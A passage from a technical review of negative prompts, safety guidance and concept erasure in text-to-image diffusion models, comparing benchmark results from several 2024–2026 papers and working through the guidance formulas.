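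The same problem makes an inverse label hard to get, because the picture meant to include the thing must score 0.3 or lower, and only about 0.6 per cent of pairs met that condition. Without the thresholds, between 4 and 8 per cent of pairs had an index below −0.1, so the thing scored noticeably higher when the prompt negated it. Many of these cases may reflect noise from the probes or ordinary variation between pictures. The human ratings are better evidence that full inversion is rare, although the raters agreed only moderately and saw pictures from just two models.

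### Pink elephants and the negative prompt

T2I-NSI doesn't show how well the negative prompt box works. In 2024, Rodríguez and colleagues published examples in which SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 drew a pink elephant, a gorilla or a white bear even when the animal was the negative prompt. For one set of pictures, the main prompt described a banana and two pieces of cheese on a plate, then added that a pink elephant "cannot be seen anywhere".

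This is an unfair test of the negative prompt because the main prompt also names the elephant. If the encoder largely ignores "cannot", the main prompt steers the image towards an elephant and the negative prompt has to cancel that. The subtraction can easily be too weak, as with the portrait prompt that leaned strongly towards glasses. The paper's main experiments also use a version of SDXL that finishes in four steps. If that version generated these pictures too, the negative prompt may have had hardly any effect. The pictures show that adding a negative prompt doesn't always fix a prompt with negated wording, but they don't show how often it fails.

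Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) built a fairer test, DCS-Bench, in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*. Each of the benchmark's 200 scenarios pairs a main prompt with an unwanted thing that the prompt never names but that FLUX-dev, an open image generator, tends to add anyway. To qualify, the thing had to appear in at least two of four test images.

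The scenarios fall into six categories:

| Relation to the prompt | Scenarios | Prompt | Thing to keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of a place | 77 | A bathroom | Bathtub |
| Typical of an event or action | 47 | A birthday party | Balloons |
| Often found with an object | 29 | A desk | Chair |
| Most common type of something | 19 | A bunch of animals in a field | Deer |
| Part of an object | 18 | A bowl of ramen | Boiled egg |
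| Typical of an occupation | 10 | A doctor | Stethoscope |

A model that answers questions about images checked whether the unwanted thing was absent. Its answers matched people's on 91 per cent of a sample of 120 images. It also rated each image from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted the prompt and how free it was from visual defects.

Ko and colleagues compared several ways of removing an unwanted thing from a picture. They tested the ordinary negative prompt as well as NASA, NAG and VSF, which make their adjustments inside the attention layers. They also tried generating the picture normally and then removing the thing with an editing model, and tested three editors, including Qwen-Image-Edit. The table shows results for FLUX-dev, run for 28 steps, and FLUX-schnell, run for four.

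| Method | Absent, FLUX-dev | Fit to prompt | Quality | Absent, FLUX-schnell | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 14.4% | 4.69 | 4.73 | 24.5% | 4.48 |
| "Without X" in the prompt | 3.9% | 4.68 | 4.77 | 4.1% | 4.51 |
| Ordinary negative prompt | 71.1% | 4.30 | 3.91 | 31.4% | 2.46 |
| NASA | 66.6% | 4.32 | 4.29 | 66.4% | 4.07 |
| NAG | 66.6% | 4.71 | 4.66 | 58.3% | 4.45 |
| VSF | 41.0% | 3.38 | 3.90 | 26.6% | 4.16 |
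| Qwen-Image-Edit | 71.8% | 4.50 | 4.72 | 71.6% | 4.55 |
| Orthogonal negative guidance | 86.9% | 4.64 | 4.63 | 85.3% | 4.39 |

On FLUX-dev, the ordinary negative prompt failed to remove the unwanted thing in 29 per cent of pictures, which is within the range Ban and colleagues found for Stable Diffusion 2. The negative prompt also lowered the quality score by 0.8 points.

On FLUX-schnell, the ordinary negative prompt hardly worked, and quality fell to 2.46 on a scale where 2 means significant defects such as malformed shapes or severe blurring. A user who types "bathtub" into the negative prompt box could get a defective picture that still contains a bathtub. The user could mistake the distortion for the effect of a safety measure, although none was involved.

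The editing model did little damage to picture quality but took more than three times as long as orthogonal negative guidance. It also performed poorly when removal meant rebuilding much of the picture. In one example, all of the editing models failed to remove a window from the wall behind a bicycle.

### Subtracting only what the two prompts don't share

Orthogonal negative guidance, the method that Ko and colleagues propose, addresses the problem that a negative prompt also subtracts whatever it has in common with the main prompt. Armandpour and colleagues' 2023 remedy made a similar correction to the noise predictions. Ko and colleagues apply theirs inside the transformer, to the information that each part of the picture takes from the text. Write Z⁺ for that information under the main prompt and Z⁻ for the same under the negative prompt. The method replaces Z⁺ with

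Z⁺ − α · [Z⁻ − (the part of Z⁻ that lies along Z⁺)]

where α sets the strength. What remains inside the brackets is at right angles to Z⁺, so subtracting it can't weaken the main prompt's own direction.

The figures from the portrait example can illustrate this, although there they stood for noise predictions. Here, "portrait of a woman" is (1, 0.2) and "glasses" is (0.4, 1). The part of the glasses vector that lies along the portrait vector is about (0.58, 0.12), which leaves (−0.18, 0.88) to subtract. With α at 4, the setting for FLUX-dev, subtracting four times this remainder from the portrait vector gives (1.7, −3.3). Subtracting four times the whole glasses vector would give (−0.6, −3.8), which would push the picture away from being a portrait.

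Images from the real model showed a similar difference. When Ko and colleagues subtracted all of Z⁻, the images deteriorated badly before the unwanted thing disappeared.

The method also computes Z⁻ from the picture forming under the main prompt, so the subtraction acts in the right places. Without this step, the guidance left handbag-shaped and lamppost-shaped distortions.

In the table, orthogonal negative guidance removes the unwanted thing most often on both models, and its scores for fit and quality are close to those of the plain prompt. It also did best in a separate survey, in which 111 participants selected every picture that fitted the prompt and didn't contain the unwanted thing. Its pictures were selected 71 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for Qwen-Image-Edit and 36 per cent for the ordinary negative prompt. The last figure is about half the removal rate in the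 table because the survey also required pictures to fit the prompt.

The same team designed the method and the benchmark and ran the comparison, so an independent test would be worth having. DCS-Bench also leaves out the hardest case for this method, because its main prompts never name the unwanted thing. If the main prompt asks for "a woman wearing glasses" and the negative prompt is "glasses", the two vectors may point in nearly the same direction. According to the formula, the part at right angles is then close to zero, which leaves little to subtract.

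### "Without a bathtub" compared with what?

Adding "without X" to the prompt made matters worse in DCS-Bench. On FLUX-dev, the share of pictures without the unwanted thing fell from 14.4 to 3.9 per cent, and on FLUX-schnell it fell from 24.5 to 4.1 per cent. This looks like the inversion that T2I-NSI almost never found, but the two benchmarks make different comparisons. Consider three prompts:

- "A bathroom"
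- "A bathroom without a bathtub"
- "A bathroom with a bathtub"

DCS-Bench compares prompts that say "without a bathtub" with prompts that don't mention one, and finds that bathtubs appear more often when the prompt says "without". T2I-NSI compares prompts that say "without" an object with prompts that ask for it, and finds that "without" makes the object slightly less common or has no effect. Both results can be true if an object is least likely to appear when the prompt doesn't mention it, more likely when the prompt says "without" it, and just as likely or slightly more likely when the prompt asks for it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* found the same order inside language models.

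The likely explanation is that "without a bathtub" adds the word "bathtub" to the prompt but only a weak signal to leave the bathtub out. This explanation doesn't require the model to reverse the meaning of "without". The effect also differs from reverse activation, in which a negative prompt that stops early brings in the object it names.

DCS-Bench probably understates how much harm mentioning an unwanted thing can do. Its unwanted things appeared in 86 per cent of FLUX-dev's pictures even when the prompt didn't mention them, which left little room for an increase. The rate can rise much further for things that seldom appear unprompted. *Do not think about pink elephant!* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with prompts for abstract ideas, such as despair or wisdom, "without" an unrelated object, such as a cat or a shoe. The object was missing from only 24 per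 cent of the pictures. The paper doesn't report how often the object appeared when the prompt didn't mention it, but few pictures of wisdom would contain a shoe by chance.

Running all three kinds of prompt on one model, with the same seeds and judges, would test this explanation directly. The test should cover both things the model often adds by itself and things it almost never adds. If the explanation is right, adding "without" should increase the rare things most.

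## Experiments that combine negative prompts with safety measures

No published experiment appears to hold a safety measure fixed while varying the user's negative prompt. The closest experiments vary the developer's safety measures. Some add safety guidance against a concept that the developer has already erased from the model, and others change the list of words that the guidance steers away from. That list pushes the image away from a text much as a negative prompt does, so the results are indirectly relevant to negative prompts.

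### Safety guidance on top of erasure

In the most direct test, Shin and colleagues used DUO to erase nudity or violence from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then generated images with either Safe Latent Diffusion (at its Medium setting) or SAFREE switched on. DUO's β setting controls how closely the modified model must stay to the original. They trained models at four values of β, from 250 (the strongest erasure) to 2,000 (the weakest).

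The nudity tests used 95 adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, and the NudeNet detector classified each image as safe or unsafe. The violence tests used 150 prompts from I2P, the collection published with Safe Latent Diffusion, and the Q16 classifier checked the images. Each safety method was run with a list of words to avoid, and again with a vector learned from harmful images in place of the words.

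The table converts their success rates into numbers of safe images.

| Task | β | DUO alone | Safe Latent Diffusion, words | SAFREE, words | Safe Latent Diffusion, learned | SAFREE, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity (of 95) | 250 | 85 | 90 | 89 | 95 | 94 |
| | 500 | 88 | 89 | 80 | 93 | 92 |
| | 1,000 | 68 | 68 | 65 | 94 | 91 |
| | 2,000 | 42 | 46 | 54 | 89 | 90 |
| Violence (of 150) | 250 | 91 | 84 | 81 | 93 | 111 |
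| | 500 | 113 | 116 | 118 | 122 | 140 |
| | 1,000 | 92 | 114 | 119 | 132 | 142 |
| | 2,000 | 28 | 87 | 86 | 114 | 125 |

(The paper gives 0.8974 for the first entry, which isn't a whole number of images out of 95. It is probably a slip for 0.8947, or 85 images.)

Of the 16 combinations of erasure and word-based guidance, 11 produced more safe images than erasure alone, four produced fewer and one made no difference. Shin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two methods are fundamentally incompatible, citing marginal gains on violence and losses on nudity.

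Adding Safe Latent Diffusion raised the success rate on nudity at β = 500 from 92.6 to 93.7 per cent, a difference of one image. Adding SAFREE lowered it to 84.2 per cent, a difference of eight images. If the runs were independent, a gap of eight would arise by chance about one time in fourteen, so one such gap among 16 comparisons is unsurprising. On violence at β = 2,000, the success rate rose from 18.7 per cent to 58.0 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 57.3 with SAFREE, a substantial gain of nearly 60 safe images out of 150 in each case.

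### The price in similarity

The claim of incompatibility is better supported when similarity to the original model's images is also considered. Shin and colleagues scored this similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. Safety guidance usually lowers the score, but a developer who can accept lower similarity could also get more safety by choosing a lower β. It is therefore fairer to compare each guided model with an unguided DUO model that has the same similarity. The last column below estimates the result for such a model by linear interpolation between the two nearest DUO models.

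| Task and β | Guidance added | Similarity | Safe, with guidance | Safe, stronger erasure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, 1,000 | Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.74 | 72% | 79% |
| Nudity, 1,000 | SAFREE | 0.67 | 68% | 92% |
| Nudity, 2,000 | Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.78 | 48% | 67% |
| Nudity, 2,000 | SAFREE | 0.68 | 57% | 92% |
| Violence, 1,000 | Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.78 | 76% | 64% |
| Violence, 1,000 | SAFREE | 0.73 | 79% | 68% |
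| Violence, 2,000 | Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.83 | 58% | 56% |
| Violence, 2,000 | SAFREE | 0.75 | 57% | 67% |

For nudity, adding word-based guidance to these lightly erased models worked less well than stronger erasure in all four cases, and much less well with SAFREE. For violence, guidance worked better than stronger erasure at β = 1,000. At β = 2,000, the large gain from Safe Latent Diffusion was about what a somewhat lower β would have achieved.

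The similarity score is measured on harmful prompts, where a safety measure is supposed to change the picture. It therefore counts putting clothes on a naked figure as a loss, and it does not measure the effect on harmless requests.

### Whether erasure is to blame

Shin and colleagues think the guidance did little because erased models no longer respond to explicit negative words. Testing this requires running the same guidance on the original model, which they didn't do, but *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) did. It found that Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded against the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 79.7 per cent of cases without a safety measure, 48.1 per cent with Safe Latent Diffusion and 27.8 per cent with SAFREE. SAFREE therefore cut the success rate by about two thirds. On Shin and colleagues' most lightly erased model, it cut the number of unsafe images by less than a quarter, from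 53 to 41. The two papers' prompts and settings may differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that SAFREE loses much of its effect on an erased model.

The case that erasure causes the failure is weaker for Safe Latent Diffusion. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested it on the original model with 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts. At the Medium setting, 35.4 per cent of images were acceptable, compared with 45.6 per cent with no safety measure. If the method already fails against these prompts on the original model, its failure on DUO may have nothing to do with erasure.

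The gains could also be small because DUO and SAFREE both stop the easier prompts, which leaves SAFREE mostly hard ones when the two are combined. SAFREE works only on text vectors, so if DUO left the text encoder unchanged, SAFREE changes each prompt the same way with or without DUO. In that case, the reason for the small gains can't literally be that the model "no longer responds to negative prompts".

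### Replacing the words with learned vectors

The learned vectors increased the number of safe images in all 16 combinations. On nudity at β = 2,000, the number rose from 46 to 89 with Safe Latent Diffusion and from 54 to 90 with SAFREE. Evidently, the erased models could still produce nudity, and guidance could still steer them away from it when given a suitable direction.

Similarity fell in all 16 combinations too. In that nudity example, it fell from 0.78 to 0.71 with Safe Latent Diffusion and from 0.68 to 0.63 with SAFREE. The largest drop was for violence at β = 500, where similarity with Safe Latent Diffusion fell from 0.64 to 0.42 while the number of safe images rose by six. DUO alone could also provide much of the benefit on nudity. At a similarity of 0.71, a DUO model would be safe about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent with the learned vector and Safe Latent Diffusion.

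Erasure may not be why the words were ineffective, because they may have been poor choices to begin with. The nudity list has 17 phrases, including "Libido", "Seductive" and "Sexual Orientation", none of which describes a naked body. The violence list has four entries, such as "bleeding" and "with a gun", and most name something visible. Word-based guidance also did better on violence. Running the learned vectors on the original model would help settle this. If they beat the words by as much there, the problem is the word list rather than erasure.

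Shin and colleagues' nudity vector, learned at β = 500, also worked on the other three checkpoints, where at least 86 of 95 images were safe. The same vector produced a harmful image when used as a prompt for the original model. The erased models therefore seem to share with the original some text direction that leads to nudity, even though the obvious words no longer reach it.

### A list that names the wrong harm

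Xiang and colleagues changed the list but not the model's weights. They ran Safe Latent Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful images for each kind of prompt and the change, in percentage points, compared with no guidance.

| Harms on the list | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts | Change, sexual | Change, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
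| No guidance | 67.2 | 52.8 | – | – |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 | +5.2 | −18.2 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 | −64.0 | −26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 | −7.8 | −46.6 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 | −2.6 | −34.2 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 | −61.4 | −32.4 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 | −18.4 | −39.2 |

The paper lists a change of −64.1 for "hate and sexual content" on sexual prompts, but its own rates give −61.4, so two digits are probably swapped. The other changes in the table are correct.

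Xiang and colleagues distinguish misdirection, where the list names a harm that the image isn't heading towards, from averaging, where the list includes the right harm but other harms dilute it. To illustrate both with invented figures, suppose the components are nudity and hate, and the model predicts (0, 0) for the empty text and (1, 0) for a sexual prompt. Plain guidance at a scale of 7.5 gives (7.5, 0). At the Max setting without momentum, Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts the prediction for the list from the prediction for the prompt and multiplies the result by 7.5.

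| List | Its prediction | Guided prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Hate | (−0.3, 1) | (9.8, −7.5) |
| Both, if the prediction lands halfway | (0.35, 0.5) | (4.9, −3.8) |

The prediction for "hate" points slightly away from nudity, so steering away from hate strengthens the push towards nudity. With both hate and nudity on the list, the nudity component falls, but not to zero.

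The measured rates follow the same order. "Hate" certainly does nothing useful for sexual prompts, but it is doubtful that it makes the results worse, because the increase is only 26 images out of 500. SAFREE showed a similar increase on the same prompts, from 67.2 to 72.6 per cent. With a longer list of 42 terms, "hate" raised the rate for Safe Latent Diffusion by only 0.2 points, and on Stable Diffusion 3 it lowered the rate by 0.8 points.

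Averaging has stronger support. Going from the matching list to all seven categories raised the harmful rate on sexual prompts from 3.2 to 48.8 per cent with Safe Latent Diffusion, from 32.6 to 63.0 per cent with SAFREE, and from 7.8 to 18.2 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3. (The paper gives the last figure's change from the unguided rate as −31.8 points, but it should be −32.8.)

"Averaging" is only a rough description, though. The encoder processes the whole list as one text, and the model's prediction for that text need not lie between its predictions for the separate harms. With the 42-term list, all seven categories together did slightly better on sexual prompts than hate and sexual content alone (25.8 against 28.2 per cent), whereas simple dilution would have made the result worse.

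The measurements inside the network are also less direct than they seem. Xiang and colleagues project each category's direction onto three dimensions, where some directions point opposite ways. The usual method for this, principal component analysis, subtracts the average first, which can make directions that largely agree appear opposed. They also calculate how much of each category the combined direction retains, but their formula reduces to the cosine of the angle between the category's direction and the combined one. A low cosine for sexual content shows that the combined direction points elsewhere, but it doesn't show that another category cancelled the sexual-content direction.

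Users' negative prompts may have the same problem. Many people paste in a long stock list, such as "ugly, blurry, extra fingers, watermark", and add the one thing they want to remove. The whole list produces a single noise prediction too, so the added term could lose most of its effect. Nobody seems to have measured this.

### Steering by one category at a time

As a remedy, Xiang and colleagues propose conflict-aware adaptive safety guidance, which keeps the seven categories separate. At every denoising step, it computes a noise prediction for each category and subtracts the prediction for the empty text to get seven harmful directions. It compares these with the direction of the user's prompt, calculated in the same way, and chooses the category with the highest cosine similarity. Safe Latent Diffusion then steers away from that category alone. With SAFREE, the method instead chooses the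 category whose removal would leave the least of the prompt's text vectors.

The table gives the percentage of harmful images on four collections of harmful prompts.

| Method | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 42.2 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 28.2 |
| SAFREE, whole list | 20.0 | 41.5 | 24.2 | 14.2 |
| SAFREE, one category | 18.9 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
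| Safe Latent Diffusion, whole list | 12.7 | 25.2 | 15.7 | 7.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, one category | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 3.9 |

Using one category at a time worked better than using the whole list in every case, with the largest gain on T2VSafetyBench, where Safe Latent Diffusion's rate fell by 15.4 points. But keeping the whole list and replacing its words with synonyms lowered that rate from 25.2 to 14.8 per cent, about two thirds of that gain. Choosing one category after this change lowered the rate by only another 4.2 points, so the list's original wording accounts for much of the 15.4-point gain.

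Xiang and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose a category from the prompt before generation began. That worked nearly as well on T2VSafetyBench (12.3 per cent) but was worse than the whole list on Unsafe Diffusion (20.1 per cent). They blame misclassified prompts and keeping the category fixed for the whole run, though the experiment can't separate these causes.

Safe Latent Diffusion hardly changed image quality on harmless captions, with an FID of 52.0 against 52.1. The extra noise predictions raised the time per image from about 4 to 10 seconds, a large increase for a service that generates millions of images.

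### Too weak and too blunt

Kil and colleagues argue that a single broad "unsafe" signal doesn't remove the harm when it is weak and damages harmless parts of the picture when it is strong. Their tests of Safe Latent Diffusion with one model and four settings show this. A vision-language model sorted each Ring-A-Bell image as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or irrelevant to the prompt, and the first two categories count as acceptable. The last column gives the FID between images for harmless captions with and without the safety measure, so lower is better.

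| Setting | Acceptable | Fully unsafe | Irrelevant | FID, harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 45.6% | 50.6% | 3.8% | – |
| Weak | 21.5% | 73.4% | 5.1% | 11.1 |
| Medium | 35.4% | 60.8% | 3.8% | 12.3 |
| Strong | 49.4% | 45.6% | 5.1% | 14.6 |
| Max | 57.0% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 18.5 |

Each stronger setting stopped more nudity but also changed harmless images more. Even at Max, nearly a third of the pictures were still fully unsafe, and more than a tenth no longer showed what the prompt described.

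An ordinary nudity detector would count that last kind of failure as a success, because a meaningless picture contains no nudity. RECE, an erasure method that extends Unified Concept Editing over several rounds, produced no fully unsafe images on these prompts, but 45.6 per cent of its pictures were irrelevant. The labels assigned by the model matched people's labels in 83 per cent of 328 cases, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

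Kil and colleagues' method divides each harm into smaller families and pairs each family with a safe alternative, such as "naked body" with "clothed person". Once the prompt's direction resembles the harmful one, the method uses attention maps to find the affected regions and pushes only those regions away from the harm and towards the alternative. It scored 96.2 per cent on Ring-A-Bell with an FID of 6.3, but took about five times as long per image as the unprotected model.

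To test whether the division into families matters, they merged each harm's families into one average. Across seven types of harm in I2P, the share of acceptable images fell from 73.6 to 67.6 per cent, a drop of about 25 images out of 420. The share for sexual content didn't change. The merged version still beat the best rival method, which scored 57.6 per cent, so most of the advantage must come from something other than the division into families. Steering at every step, instead of waiting for a sign of harm, lowered the acceptable share further, to 63.8 per cent, and made images fit their prompts less well. This is fairly good evidence that constant steering makes results worse even by the measure it is meant to improve.

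Kil and colleagues also compared separate lists for each harm with one list for all seven. With the single list, SAFREE's average share of acceptable pictures fell from 54.5 to 41.9 per cent, but Safe Latent Diffusion's rose from 39.5 to 44.3 per cent at the Max setting. Safe Latent Diffusion still did worse with the full list on sexual content and violence, by 8 and 7 points, which is consistent with Xiang and colleagues' findings even though the higher average seems to contradict them. The average rose because results improved for self-harm, harassment and shocking images. With the separate list for self-harm, only 5 per cent of pictures had been acceptable, compared with 43 per cent with no safety measure, possibly because the guidance had ruined many of them.

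*Decoupled Safety Control* identifies a similar problem. In many methods, the same harmful text determines what to avoid, how unsafe the current image is, which way to push and when to stop. The paper's method separates these decisions. At each step, it checks whether a correction would also push against what the user asked for, and skips the correction if the overlap is too large. Adding it to Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the success rate of Ring-A-Bell attacks from 48.1 to 8.9 per cent and improved FID on ordinary captions from 36.5 to 32.7, which shows that improving safety does not always reduce image quality.

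### Combinations that add up

Adding a second safety measure sometimes helps. *Decoupled Safety Control* also tested Safety-Guided Flow, which steers denoising away from unsafe examples. Adding it to SAFREE cut the success rate of Ring-A-Bell attacks from 27.8 to 5.1 per cent, and adding it to Safe Latent Diffusion cut the rate from 48.1 to 22.8 per cent.

Kil and colleagues also tested the combination with SAFREE and found almost no benefit. The acceptable share rose from 83.5 to 84.8 per cent on Ring-A-Bell, a difference of one image, and fell from 54.5 to 49.5 per cent on I2P. They count irrelevant pictures as failures and partly unsafe ones as acceptable, so the same images could get very different results under the two scoring systems.

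*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) combines erasure in the text encoder with methods that alter the image network, including ESD. The paper describes the effects as synergistic. Adding the text-encoder change to ESD barely affected how well images matched ordinary captions, with a CLIP score of 0.306 compared with 0.307 for ESD alone.

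The measures in these pairs act on different information or in different parts of the model. Shin and colleagues got their worst results when they added a list of words to a model that had already learned to avoid what those words describe, and they got better results when images supplied the direction. Measures may therefore work better together when they don't depend on the same text having the same effect. This is a guess from a handful of pairs, but anyone with an open-weights model could test it.

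### Predictions against results

The table compares the deductions from the guidance formulas with the nearest experiments.

| Prediction | Nearest result | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed push is too weak for some images and too strong for others | More safety and more damage at each stronger setting (Kil and colleagues) | Well |
| The push fades when the prompt resembles the unwanted text | Milder settings fail on adversarial nudity prompts (Kil and colleagues) | Only partly |
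| Erased words lose their force as negative text | SAFREE gains little on nudity after erasure (Shin and colleagues) | Plausible, but overlap could explain it |
| On a fully trained ESD model, the erased word brings its concept back | None | Untested |
| At Max, Safe Latent Diffusion cancels or reverses the user's negative prompt | None | Untested |

The fading push is the guidance collapse that Jain and colleagues describe. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) extends the argument to newer models that predict velocity instead of noise and applies it to short prompts that name the unwanted thing.

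Collapse can explain why a safety measure has no effect, but not why it makes results worse. If the predictions for the prompt and the harmful list coincide, Safe Latent Diffusion's correction shrinks to zero and only plain guidance remains, so the results should match those without a safety measure. At the Weak setting, however, acceptable images fell from 36 to 17 out of 79, a much larger drop than chance would produce. Misdirection could cause this drop if the list covered harms other than nudity. Repeating the run with only "nudity" on the list would test this.

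For erased words, Shin and colleagues counted finished pictures but didn't measure the model's noise prediction for "nudity", so their results can't show whether the word itself had lost its effect.

### Testing the user's own negative prompt

An experiment on the user's side needs four versions of each image from the same seed: one with neither the negative prompt nor the safety measure, one with each alone, and one with both. If r is the share of images that contain the unwanted thing, the interaction is

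[r(both) − r(safety measure alone)] − [r(negative prompt alone) − r(neither)]

Suppose that the negative prompt "glasses" lowers the share of portraits with glasses from 60 to 20 per cent when the safety measure is off, but only from 60 to 45 per cent when it is on. The interaction is the difference between these drops of 40 and 15 points, which is 25 points, so the safety measure removes more than half of the negative prompt's effect. An interaction of zero would mean that the negative prompt works equally well either way.

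The experiment needs a larger sample than most of these studies used. With 95 seeds, as in the nudity test by Shin and colleagues, it would reliably detect only an interaction of about 26 points or more. Detecting one of 10 points takes roughly 660 seeds, or somewhat fewer if the analysis accounts for the four images sharing a seed. The judge should also have a category for ruined pictures, since a blurred portrait without recognisable glasses would otherwise count as a success. At the 4 seconds per image that Xiang and colleagues measured for Safe Latent Diffusion, generating four images for each of 660 seeds, or 2,640 in total, would take about three hours on a single H100 processor.

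## Measurements of which harmless words an erased model distorts

Concept erasure rarely changes only the concept that the developer chose, so a harmless prompt can produce a distorted picture even when the negative prompt box is empty. After developers erase "cup" from Stable Diffusion, for example, the model draws wine glasses about half as often as before. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured this damage in concepts that are similar in meaning to the erased one, often appear with it or merely look like it.

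### Why one erased word moves its neighbours

Captions about cups and captions about wine glasses describe similar pictures, so CLIP's text encoder gives "cup" and "wine glass" similar vectors. In cross-attention, the U-Net multiplies every word's vector by the same matrices to get K and V. No weights belong to "cup" alone, so a developer can't remove the concept just by deleting its weights.

Write W for one of these matrices, c for the vector of the erased word and a for the vector of its replacement. The developer wants the new matrix to treat c as the old one treated a. The smallest change that achieves this is

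new W = W + (Wa − Wc) cᵀ / ‖c‖²

and for any other word v, the result is

new W · v = Wv + (c · v / ‖c‖²) · (Wa − Wc)

If the vectors all have the same length, the factor in front of the last bracket is the cosine similarity between the two words. Suppose the similarity to "cup" is 0.7 for "wine glass" and 0.1 for "bus". The output for "wine glass" shifts 70 per cent as far as the output for "cup", and the output for "bus" shifts 10 per cent as far, both in the direction of the replacement.

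Real methods are more complicated than the formula. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) adds terms that hold chosen words in place, and ESD retrains whole layers. Still, the formula suggests that damage should grow with a word's similarity to the erased word and with the distance between the erased word and its replacement.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested how far the damage spreads. They took 25 things in five groups, such as dogs and musical instruments, and erased one at a time by mapping it to the empty prompt. They then generated 500 images of each thing and checked whether the correct label was among an image classifier's top five. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, clearly damaged images of the other four dogs and left nearly everything else unaffected. Erasing one thing could also damage a second more than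 erasing the second damaged the first.

Images of "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small shelter for bells on a roof) got worse whatever the team erased. The original model drew these two correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, against nearly 100 per cent for the other words, so a small shift may be enough to spoil a word that the model already draws unreliably. A user who got a distorted oboe would have no reason to suspect that the cause was the erasure of an unrelated concept, such as a dog.

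### What the replacement does to the picture

The replacement determines what users see when they ask for the erased thing, and images for neighbouring words also shift partway toward it. Most of the table follows from the training targets, but the last row describes pictures from a real model.

| Replacement | Likely result of asking for the erased thing |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | A picture of nothing in particular |
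| Opposite direction, as in ESD | Something with no obvious link to the request |
| Parent class, such as "dog" for "English springer" | A generic dog |
| Sibling, such as "moving van" for "garbage truck" | A clear picture of the wrong thing |
| Clothed version of the same scene | Added clothes, or a blur |

Bui and colleagues compared seven replacements for the same erased word. A synonym did the least damage to other words but also erased the least, since a model that maps "garbage truck" to "waste collection vehicle" still draws a garbage truck. Unrelated words did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Apart from synonyms, sibling words preserved other words best in all five groups.

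In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they kept the erasure method fixed and varied the replacement for ten concepts. Distant replacements suppressed the target more strongly than near-synonyms but did the most damage to neighbours and to a broad pool of other concepts. This agrees with the formula, in which moving the erased word farther also moves every nearby word farther.

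The clothed replacement comes from Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*. They used an image editor to add clothing that suited the scene to each of 109 images containing nudity, then trained the model to turn a noisy version of each original into its clothed version. Some of the resulting images show clothes, while others have a local blur or a texture like a censor's mark. The model draws the blur itself, but a user could easily mistake it for the work of an output checker.

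VisualErase also retrains the prediction for the empty prompt, which guidance uses for every image. In a test that erased Van Gogh's style, the FID on everyday captions (lower is better) rose from 14.0 for the original model to 16.0 after retraining only the predictions for prompts, and to 22.0 after retraining the empty-prompt prediction as well. Adding a training term that trains the model to keep its old behaviour on the edited pictures brought the FID back down to 14.7.

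This design could interact with a user's negative prompt. If training succeeds, the model makes the same prediction for the prompt and the empty text when nudity starts to form, so guidance has no difference to amplify and the result is the clothed target. A user who types "blurry" replaces the empty-text prediction with one that VisualErase didn't train directly. Because the two predictions then differ, guidance at a scale of 7.5 overshoots the clothed target by an amount that depends on "blurry". This is a deduction from the formula, and a few hundred pairs of images would be enough to check it.

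### Red cars and red buses

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) made the broadest measurements, in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. Their benchmark, SEE, covers 79 everyday objects in 11 broader classes, such as vehicles and furniture. For each object, they wrote 64 prompts that combine its name with up to three attributes, as in "small red wooden car", for 5,056 prompts in total. They generated four images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and with each of six erased versions. The erasure methods were ESD, UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM and AdvUnlearn. MACE and SPM add small trained modules, and AdvUnlearn trains against adversarial prompts.

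One example shows that erasure can be both too narrow and too broad. A model with "car" erased still drew a red car, and a model with "red car" erased had trouble drawing a red bus.

The table gives the results from CLIP, one of four automatic judges. The first column of figures covers the erased object with all its attributes, and the second covers everything the erasure should have left intact. The third comes from a separate test for leaking attributes.

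| Method | Erased object still appears | Other objects appear | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

Every method still produced the erased object in about a quarter to a third of images, mostly when the prompt added attributes to its name. Every method also lost a large share of the objects it should have kept, especially those closest to the target. Erasing "cup" cut the recognition rate for wine glasses from 91 per cent to between 41 and 47 per cent in the four models for which Saha and colleagues list this case.

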